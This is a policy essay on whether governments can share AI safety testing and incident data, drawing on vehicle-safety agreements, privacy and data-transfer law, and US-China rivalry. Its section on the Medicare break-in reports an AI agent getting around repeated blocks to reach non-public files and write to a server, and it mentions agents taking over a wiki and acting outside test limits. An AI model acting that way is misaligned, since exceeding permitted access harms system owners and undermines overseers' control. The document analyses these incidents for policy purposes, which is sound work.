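There are two UN agreements on vehicle safety because countries enforce their safety rules in two different ways. In Europe and Japan, an official body approves a type of car or part before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal standards. The government later buys and tests some of the cars, and can order a recall.

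The 1958 agreement suits the European approach. Its members write common technical rules for parts like brakes, headlights and seat belts, and each country chooses which ones to apply. If Germany and Japan both apply the rule on headlights, Japan has to accept a headlight that Germany has approved. This combines harmonisation with mutual recognition, and it has worked for more than sixty years. China hasn't joined, and neither has the United States, partly because its government doesn't issue approvals it could exchange.

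The 1998 agreement was a way to include them. The EU, the United States and China are all members. Members agree on global technical regulations by consensus, but they don't have to accept each other's approvals. A country that votes for a regulation must begin considering it at home, but it can then decide not to adopt it.

The obvious weakness is that countries can delay. In 2008 the members agreed on a regulation to make car bonnets and bumpers less deadly to pedestrians. The United States voted for it, but its road safety agency didn't propose a matching national rule until September 2024.

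Science|Business quotes Robert MacDougall of Deloitte, who suggested the UN's seat belt specifications as a model for AI. The specifications took effect in 1970, and many countries then passed laws requiring belts. But the order of events doesn't show that the UN text caused those laws, and the United States had required belts in new cars since 1968.

The 1998 agreement fits AI better than the 1958 one because neither the EU nor the United States approves frontier models before release. Governments could agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and each could decide what to do with the results. The comparison with cars fails because AI lacks similar evidence. Engineers can crash fifty cars and compare the results with thousands of real accidents every year. Nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI failures, so governments can't easily check whether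 a good test score means that a model is safe.

### Lessons from four technical fields

Faveri and colleagues, writing for the International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence, looked for lessons in nanomaterials, environmental data, telecommunications and web architecture. They recommend rules that can adapt as technology changes, early agreement on definitions and measurements, ways to verify compliance so that people can trust it, and collaboration between engineers and regulators.

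The advice on definitions is the most useful for AI. In 2011 the Commission defined a nanomaterial by the size of its particles, before laboratories could reliably measure them in many products. The NanoDefine project, one of the four cases, then had to develop the methods. Governments still need to develop ways to measure whether AI is "meaningfully helping" someone make a weapon, as the Seoul ministers put it.

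### What separates lasting links from failed ones

Measurable tests help a lot but aren't enough. Electrical safety is about as measurable as radio interference, yet the arrangement worked only for radio interference. Regulators also need a reason to trust the foreign laboratory, and the best one seems to be that they have inspected it or watched the people who do. Chemical regulators had this reason from early on, while the FDA didn't have it until 2019.

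Whether a link lasts also depends on how much control a government gives up. It gives up very little by sharing chemical data, because it can read a foreign study and still ban the product. It gives up more under the 1958 vehicle agreement, but only for rules it has chosen to share. The data arrangements were much harder to defend in court because they required Europeans to give up a protection while the American rules remained different.

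Courts that can strike down an arrangement make it less likely to last, at least if it is weak, but they can also improve its replacement. Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson had no power over the intelligence agencies, while the review court that replaced it can issue binding decisions. How long a link lasts is a poor measure of its quality, since Safe Harbour lasted almost four times as long as Privacy Shield but protected people less.

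Shared tests of frontier models would meet some of these conditions already:

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Where AI safety tests are now |
|---|---|---|
| Different laboratories get the same result | Chemicals and radio interference | Fairly good for hacking puzzles, worse when people judge the answers |
| Someone inspects the laboratories | Chemicals, and medicines after 2014 | Institutes share code and logs, but there is no regular inspection system |
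| Countries share the rule or keep the final decision | Chemicals and both vehicle agreements | Each government keeps its own decision |
| The regulators want the arrangement | Medicines, after a failed first attempt | Safety institutes do; most of them have no power to enforce anything |
| One politician can't easily cancel it | The Data Privacy Framework is weak on this | American testing relies on an executive order and voluntary agreements |
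| There is a fallback if it ends | Standard contract clauses | A government can run its own tests if it can get access to the model |

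## Where do privacy and ethics rules obstruct shared safety work?

Privacy and data rules mostly obstruct shared safety work when foreign investigators need raw records, such as a log of everything an AI agent read and did. They rarely stop a company or government from telling another country what went wrong. In the AI incidents of 2026, the documented delays came mainly from companies that were slow to report and had no clear duty to report. The best evidence that data rules can block cooperation comes from medical research and company audits.

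### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, OpenAI set an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around repeated blocks and reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also wrote files to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information.

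A deeper intrusion could have done much more harm. Services Australia, which runs the portal, holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent enters the portal |
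| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute find out |

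The AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in after 92 days, and OpenAI told no one in Australia for the first 83. Nothing in the timeline suggests that a privacy rule caused the delay. The agent was working for OpenAI rather than a customer, the company's review found no patient records, and OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in its first email.

The review of the case by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and not for an agent that breaks in while doing routine research.

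Outsiders still disagree about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived code from the website directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password, so the agent might have just followed the site's directions. But OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions and had created a test file there, which sounds like more than reading a badly configured website. The agent's log could probably settle this, but as of late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released it.

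### Incident reports and agent logs

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal ground to put personal data in an incident report. A reporting duty in EU law provides one, so the developer can include necessary personal details in a report to the EU's AI Office. A reporting duty in California law doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so the developer would need a different ground.

A first incident report seldom needs to name anyone, so privacy rules obstruct reporting less than it might seem. California's SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI could have provided all four for the Medicare break-in without mentioning any patient.

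Privacy rules can make an AI agent's logs hard to share. An agent that searches a hospital's computers copies whatever it reads into its log, so the log of a break-in can contain the stolen data. Investigators want that log because it shows what the agent was trying to do, what blocked it and whether it understood that it was breaking a rule.

Outside researchers can learn a surprising amount without a company's own records. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records on the web to trace agents that seemed to come from OpenAI. It found an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Education Department website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). But Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the other activity to OpenAI, and would probably have needed the company's records to do so.

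There is no good public example of privacy law stopping an AI company from reporting an incident. Companies have kept quiet for other reasons. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that the industry has no standard for reporting misbehaviour that shows up in training and testing. In September, OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

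Privacy law can even help investigators find out about an incident. In 2025, personal data about applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales ended up in ChatGPT. A mandatory scheme, described in IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025), required the state agency responsible to inform the privacy commissioner. Such a scheme doesn't guarantee speed, though, as the AI Incident Database dates the breach to 12 March and the notification to 6 October.

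### Requests from foreign authorities

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or regulator's order that a company hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company can still send the data if it has another ground under the GDPR.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The article covers all data, so removing the names from a log doesn't exempt it. The fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious.

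Data rules like these two articles obstruct shared enforcement more than shared testing. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, so a Chinese developer would have to assume that it counts as a law enforcement body. Britain's AI Security Institute only runs tests and can't order anyone to hand over data, so neither article clearly applies to a voluntary exchange with it.

Ordinary data-transfer rules can also stop voluntary cooperation, as they have in medical research. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, a Finnish health institute stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a long-running diabetes study. The NIH couldn't accept the EU's standard contract terms because, as a federal agency, it couldn't submit to European courts and auditors. The US centre that tests AI models is also a federal body and would probably have the same problem.

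China's restrictions have also blocked foreign inspectors. For more than a decade, the American audit regulator couldn't fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. Article 36 dates only from 2021, so older rules on secrecy and securities explain most of the dispute.

These obstructions have been demonstrated in other fields. For AI safety institutes they are still only feared, partly because the institutes have hardly tried to exchange this sort of data.

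Some barriers to sharing protect companies' confidential information rather than personal privacy. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the European Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have a confidentiality arrangement. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. A British tester could therefore find it hard to get a Californian report even if it contained no personal data.

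### Testing for bias

Suppose a developer wants to check whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to patients from one ethnic group. The developer may need to know real patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data.

The AI Act's permission to use such data against bias was originally in Article 10 and covered only high-risk AI. The amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The developer must strictly need the data, and must:

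- show that invented or anonymous data wouldn't work
- replace names with codes and restrict who can see the data
- keep the data away from other parties
- delete it once the bias is fixed or the retention period ends
- record why it needed the data

The third condition is a problem for joint testing. A Japanese institute could receive the chatbot's scores but not the patient records behind them, so it couldn't rerun the test on the same records. The institutes that tested Llama in 2024 could compare logs to explain why their scores differed, but that would be much harder in this case.

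The permission also covers only work on bias, so a developer that wanted to use real patient records to test whether an agent leaks them would need a different legal ground.

Still, the obstacle from rules on sensitive data in bias testing is mostly hypothetical, and it is probably the least important one for frontier safety because it hardly affects work on severe risks. Virologists can test whether a model can help make a pathogen without data on anyone's ethnicity. The safety institutes' joint exercise on data leaks ran agents with simulated tools, so it didn't need real patients' data either.

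### Monitoring users for misuse

Developers read some of what their users write. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text), content review, and manual and automated analysis. Gizmodo reports that the company uses personal data such as prompts to prevent misuse, and that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single messages.

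Looking for patterns is sensible but more intrusive, because the company has to keep a user's conversations and link them to one account. One question about growing a virus could come from a student, but twenty questions over two months, moving from growing the virus to spreading it through the air, would be more worrying.

The GDPR requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete it when the purpose ends. Preventing misuse can count as a legitimate interest, but the company has to weigh it against its users' rights. Chat histories also contain a lot of health information, and the rules on sensitive data have no general exception for AI safety. To protect confidentiality, hospitals and law firms often want a service that deletes their prompts at once, but then the developer can't detect a pattern of misuse that develops over two months.

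In China, by contrast, generative AI providers that discover someone using their service for illegal activity must act, keep records and report it to the authorities. This duty covers bomb-making, and it can also cover political speech. Providers must also protect what users type and may not keep identifiable records illegally.

American law allows a lot of monitoring but restricts what companies do with the results. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops communications companies from disclosing the content of messages. Its exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury was written for disclosures to American authorities. It's unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots, so a cautious company might send a warning about a user in Lyon through the FBI instead of directly to a French institute.

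The documented failure stemmed more from company policy than from law. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations involving violence. It considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its own threshold of an imminent and credible risk. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have warned the police, but it would also have sent them the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

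### One break-in under three legal systems

Suppose an agent does what OpenAI's agent did but gets further and copies the health records of 12,000 patients into its log. For simplicity, assume the hospital, the patients and the developer are all in one jurisdiction.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the hospital must tell | The privacy regulator within 72 hours, and patients if the risk to them is high; the cybersecurity authority if the incident is significant | Patients and the federal health department within 60 days, and local media if over 500 people in a state are affected | The authorities immediately, and patients unless the hospital has effectively prevented harm |
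| Whom the developer must tell | The AI Office, if this is a serious incident and the Act covers the model | Probably nobody under SB 53, unless someone got hurt or the model deceived its developer in a dangerous way | The authorities, if its own network had a serious enough incident or it leaked the records |
| Sending the records abroad | Needs a legal ground and a valid transfer route | Needs patients' permission or an exception; can be illegal if the recipient is in China | Needs a government security assessment, plus approval if a foreign enforcement body asked for them |
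| What a foreign safety institute could lawfully learn | How the agent got in and what it did, without patient details | The same | The same, if officials don't treat it as important data or a secret |

In the EU, privacy law could bring the incident to the safety regulator's attention. Copying patients' records breaches a law that protects fundamental rights, and such a breach is one of the AI Act's criteria for a serious incident. If the agent had taken only spending statistics, as in Australia, the AI Office might have had no right to a report. If the companies are right that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, there might be no duty to report in either case.

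EU rules also treat allied countries' safety institutes differently from one another. The EU has found that Britain and South Korea protect data adequately, and both findings cover public bodies. Its findings for Canada and the United States don't; the Canadian one covers only organisations subject to the country's commercial privacy law. A European developer could therefore send a log containing patients' details to the British institute more easily than to the Canadian or American one. The developer would still have to show that the institute needed those details, and usually the institute wouldn't need them.

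In the United States, data on 12,000 patients is enough to trigger the Justice Department's rule on bulk data, even with the names removed. The rule targets commercial deals, so sharing data for free with a Chinese institute might fall outside it, but I doubt many company lawyers would want to test that.

A foreign institute could also build a fake hospital portal and see whether the model breaks in, which requires no patient data. Such tests can reveal real misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute found the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model taking unsanctioned actions on outside systems during a hacking test.

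Most of the duties in the table don't apply to the Medicare case, since no patient data was involved. Australia has started to close its own gap. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the recommendations don't create a reporting duty or set a start date.

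### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is redaction. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the medical file of Anna Weber, a 54-year-old with a rare kidney disease, and then searched for her home address. An engineer can replace her name with "Patient A", and a foreign tester will still see that the agent opened a medical file and searched for the patient's address.

But her age, disease and town might identify her anyway. If the engineer removes those too, the tester may not be able to tell why the agent chose her. Redaction is also slow. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, so software would have to do most of the redacting in a review that size, and it would miss some names. Redaction also doesn't solve the problem of exports to China under the Justice Department's rule or from China under Article 36.

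Companies can share findings instead of data. OpenAI's delayed email to Services Australia did this reasonably well, explaining in a few sentences what the agent had done without including patient information. Services Australia could check the explanation because it owned the server, but a British institute would have had to trust OpenAI. A summary can also leave important questions in dispute, including, in this case, whether the agent hacked anything.

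China restricts some findings as well. Since 2021 its rules have barred people from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. That year, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. If a Chinese lab caught its agent exploiting an unknown flaw, the lab would have a strong reason not to tell foreign testers the details.

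Testing on site lets foreign experts see records without taking them home. In 2022, American and Chinese authorities agreed on this kind of access for audits, and American inspectors spent several weeks in Hong Kong examining the files of two accounting firms. They gained access only after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and safety institutes can't make a comparable threat.

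The visitors would have to travel, because EU and Chinese regulators both treat remote access from abroad as a data export. Their notes could also count as an export if they contained personal data. A tester with secret questions about pathogens would have to bring them into a building the host controls, and the tester's government might worry about that more than the host worries about the patient data.

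A secure computing environment is a more practical version of the same idea. The records stay on a protected server, the foreign tester sends a program to run on them, and only approved results leave it. Researchers in England already study the records of tens of millions of patients this way through OpenSAFELY. They write their programs using invented records, the system runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them.

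This would work well for counting things in AI logs, such as how often an agent kept going after a refusal. It would work less well for understanding an unfamiliar failure, because somebody usually has to read the log before they know what to count. The tester also has to trust that the host hasn't deleted the embarrassing parts. If the host and the tester are rivals, each may suspect the server's owner of copying whatever the other side puts on it.

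Finally, lawmakers could exempt safety work from some data rules. The United States did something similar for cybersecurity in 2015, when Congress protected companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of an attack, as long as they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it, so companies can't count on such protection lasting.

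In 2019, after a favourable opinion from the EDPB, European financial regulators agreed on safeguards that let them share personal data with regulators abroad, including American ones, within existing law. The EU's AI Office could try to negotiate a similar arrangement with foreign safety institutes. Such an arrangement would make transfers from the AI Office lawful under the GDPR, but it wouldn't override Chinese law or make a company hand over its logs.

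A broad privacy-law exemption for "AI safety" would be risky. Chinese officials could use it to monitor political speech, since *anquan* covers that too, and Western agencies might be tempted to use it for ordinary surveillance. An exemption for named dangers, such as help with biological weapons or agents breaking into other people's computers, would be harder to abuse. A narrow exemption wouldn't have sped up the Medicare report, though, because OpenAI didn't need an exemption to send the same email in August.

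## Does rivalry between states limit convergence more than differing rules do?

Rivalry seems to limit safety cooperation between the United States and China more than their privacy and ethics rules do. Differing rules and a lack of trust between regulators have limited cooperation between the EU and the United States more than rivalry has, although American security controls became a serious obstacle in 2026. Rivalry also gives governments a reason to talk, because each could mistake the other's accident for an attack.

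According to the rivalry explanation, governments hold back from shared safety rules because they are competing for advantage. Suppose a thorough test for biological weapons knowledge delays each new model by six weeks. If American and Chinese developers both wait, neither falls behind, but if only the Americans wait, they fall six weeks behind. Each government therefore wants proof that the other country's developers are testing, and would want it even if the two countries had identical privacy laws.

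Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares two plans from July 2025, one from the White House and one from a state-backed conference in Shanghai. The US and Chinese governments want their chatbots to express very different politics, yet both plans favour fast adoption, exports and open-source models, and treat safety as secondary. The article concludes that neither government wants strong safety measures that a competitor might ignore.

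### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls have already hindered one discussion of AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that American experts came to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation wanted the chip controls lifted. He doesn't mention privacy or content rules as a cause of the talks' failure.

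The two governments also disagree about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes China's reply that the United States was trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

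Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that an American official saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This dispute could make joint testing harder, because the answers and logs that testers swap are also what a company needs for distillation. A few hundred answers about viruses wouldn't help much in training a rival chatbot, but complete logs from thousands of agent tasks might.

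### Limits on foreign access to American models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

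Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It couldn't tell foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June the government let some vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. HSF Kramer says the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but two weeks later MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

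The order was legally unusual. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions since 2009 that using cloud software remotely wasn't an export. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued.

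This partly supports the rivalry explanation. European privacy and ethics laws had nothing to do with the order. The US government was worried about AI-enabled hacking, which is also on the EU's list of severe risks, and responded by shutting out its allies along with China. It seems to have shut out allies because it feared China and Russia, not because of rivalry with Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. The paper suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

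Companies' choices mattered too. EU institutions had no access to Mythos even before the order, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to its new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying the AI Office would use its August powers to get access to Mythos if necessary.

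The damage to working relationships seems to have been limited. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures called the restrictions self-defeating, but that trust between European and American cybersecurity experts stayed strong after years of joint operations. This fits the history of medicines inspections, where regulators came to trust each other by working together.

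### Trade pressure on the EU

The United States has also used trade to push against European digital rules. In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in those rules. A month later, the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

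These complaints were mostly about rules for online platforms and taxes on digital services, not the safety duties for frontier models. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules in 2026, but the standards were late and many European companies also wanted a delay, so it's hard to say how much American pressure contributed. The EU's power to fine frontier developers took effect on schedule that August.

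### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each set up an international group for AI. Both focus mainly on who builds, sells and gets to use AI, and neither has safety testing among its main projects.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the physical things AI depends on, such as minerals, chips, data centres and undersea cables. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, wants American-led systems to become the global default, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. The EU joined in June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

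In November, ten members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The EU did not sign.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined shortly afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 members, which don't include the United States or any EU country. Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry counted 38 members by November.

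| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by August 2026 | 38 countries by November 2026, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa |
| Aims | Secure AI supply chains among American partners and compete with China | Train people in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with users, and support the UN |
| Delivered so far | A training initiative with Stanford University, a pilot cargo project for Panama, and plans for five working groups | A founding agreement, which China was first to ratify; the organisation is still being set up |
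| Place of safety | Protecting technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse | An official aim, but not one of its three work priorities |

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the American group but found few tangible results by August. The Panama project would track cargo, which could also help officials enforce export controls on chips. Bean says the State Department requested $50 billion for it, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) gives the figure as $50 million, a far more plausible price for a customs pilot. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people have protested against a proposed technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields.

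WAICO has delivered even less, but it is only a few months old. Its July launch coincided with an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). SESEC asks whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese standards by default. If those standards included China's content tests, WAICO could spread the kind of rule that governments find hardest to share.

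The division between the two groups is incomplete. None of the ten countries that signed the November declaration belongs to WAICO, but Kenya, one of WAICO's founding members, also helped launch the network of safety institutes with the United States and Britain.

### Comparing three pairs

If differing rules are the main limit, governments with similar privacy and ethics laws should cooperate most on safety. If rivalry is the main limit, cooperation should fall as rivalry rises.

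| | EU and US | US and China | EU and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in privacy and ethics rules | Large on privacy and discrimination, smaller on political speech | Very large on political speech, large on privacy | Smaller on the text of privacy law, very large on political speech and state access to data |
| Rivalry | Low to moderate: allies with trade disputes | High: chips, copied models and military power | Moderate: trade and security disputes, but less of a race for the best model |
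| Safety cooperation | Most: joint testing, and similar written safety plans in the EU and California | Some: talks, an undefined incident channel and statements on human control of weapons | Least: declarations signed with many other countries, and general talks on digital policy |
| Prediction if rules matter most | Most or middle, depending on whether speech or privacy counts more | Least | Middle or most, for the same reason |
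| Prediction if rivalry matters most | Most | Least | Middle |

The United States and China have the incident channel, while Brussels and Beijing have discussed AI but have no publicly known equivalent. Neither rivalry nor differing rules explains this, since on either account the United States and China should cooperate least. The likely reason is that these two countries have the most powerful models, so each has more to fear from the other's accidents than from Europe's.

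The *kind* of cooperation fits the rivalry explanation better. American and European officials have worked together on test methods, while American and Chinese officials have agreed to warn each other, which doesn't require either side to hand over a model or explain how its tests work.

Cooperation within each pair has also changed while the rules stayed much the same. The United States took a smaller part in summit statements and joint testing in 2025 than in 2024. Its president had changed, but European and American privacy laws barely had. The United States and China resumed talks in 2026, although Chinese censorship was as strict as ever. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws.

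Differing rules matter more than rivalry once governments want to rely on each other's evidence. The EU and the United States were close allies, yet most of their 1998 agreement on product testing failed. Contract terms also stopped a Finnish institute from sending diabetes data to American researchers.

The three pairs show that neither rivalry nor different laws make safety cooperation impossible, but they can't show how much each one limits it. The pairs also differ in military alliances, trade and computing power, and with only three cases, any of these differences could produce the same ranking.

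The two causes are also hard to separate, because rivalry produces some of the differences in rules. The US Justice Department's limits on selling bulk data to China are one such difference in data rules. If the rivalry ended, some of these differences would probably disappear too.

### Could governments cooperate despite the rivalry?

The American government rejects global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in New Delhi. President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes his post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump's argument has some merit, because a global rule that American companies obeyed and Chinese companies evaded would be worse for the United States than no rule.

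But leading in AI doesn't protect a country from another country's models. Moonshot's Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, was among those that acted outside the limits of their safety tests in 2026. If such a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital is no safer because an American laboratory has a better model. The United States can also reject a world regulator and still make narrow agreements with China, as the Trump administration has done.

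Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models and ways of attacking them in tests, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. She says China won't accept "being folded passively into" review systems that the United States designs alone. She has a good point about reciprocity in testing, because American officials can download DeepSeek's models, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to theirs in China. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

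Strict reciprocity, however, can leave both sides waiting. If China won't share a testing method until it gets access to the Mythos model, and Washington won't allow that, neither side learns from the other. Governments could instead exchange what each can safely give, such as one incident report for another, without demanding equal access to models.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower exchange without bargaining, in which technical officials would meet regularly to share how they test for hacking, weapons and dangerous malfunctions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now, and would keep chip controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks.

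Their plan is realistic but modest, since they say the two sides shouldn't even aim for shared norms. Methods could still converge without an agreement. Singer cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who said that a Shanghai laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. Keeping export controls out of the talks would be harder, because in June Washington used one to respond to a failure of a model's safeguards. Chinese officials could fairly ask why the talks should exclude export controls when Washington has used one for AI safety.

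Others think shared danger will push governments and companies towards agreement. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead an effective global response. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a possible future in which developers' safety practices converge as their models become equally capable.

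Shared danger has so far had mixed success in getting rival states to cooperate. Mythos helped bring Washington and Beijing back to talks, but within ten weeks it had also led Washington to shut out foreign users. Shared danger should encourage more cooperation on AI agents that ignore their own developers than on hacking tools, which some governments want for themselves.
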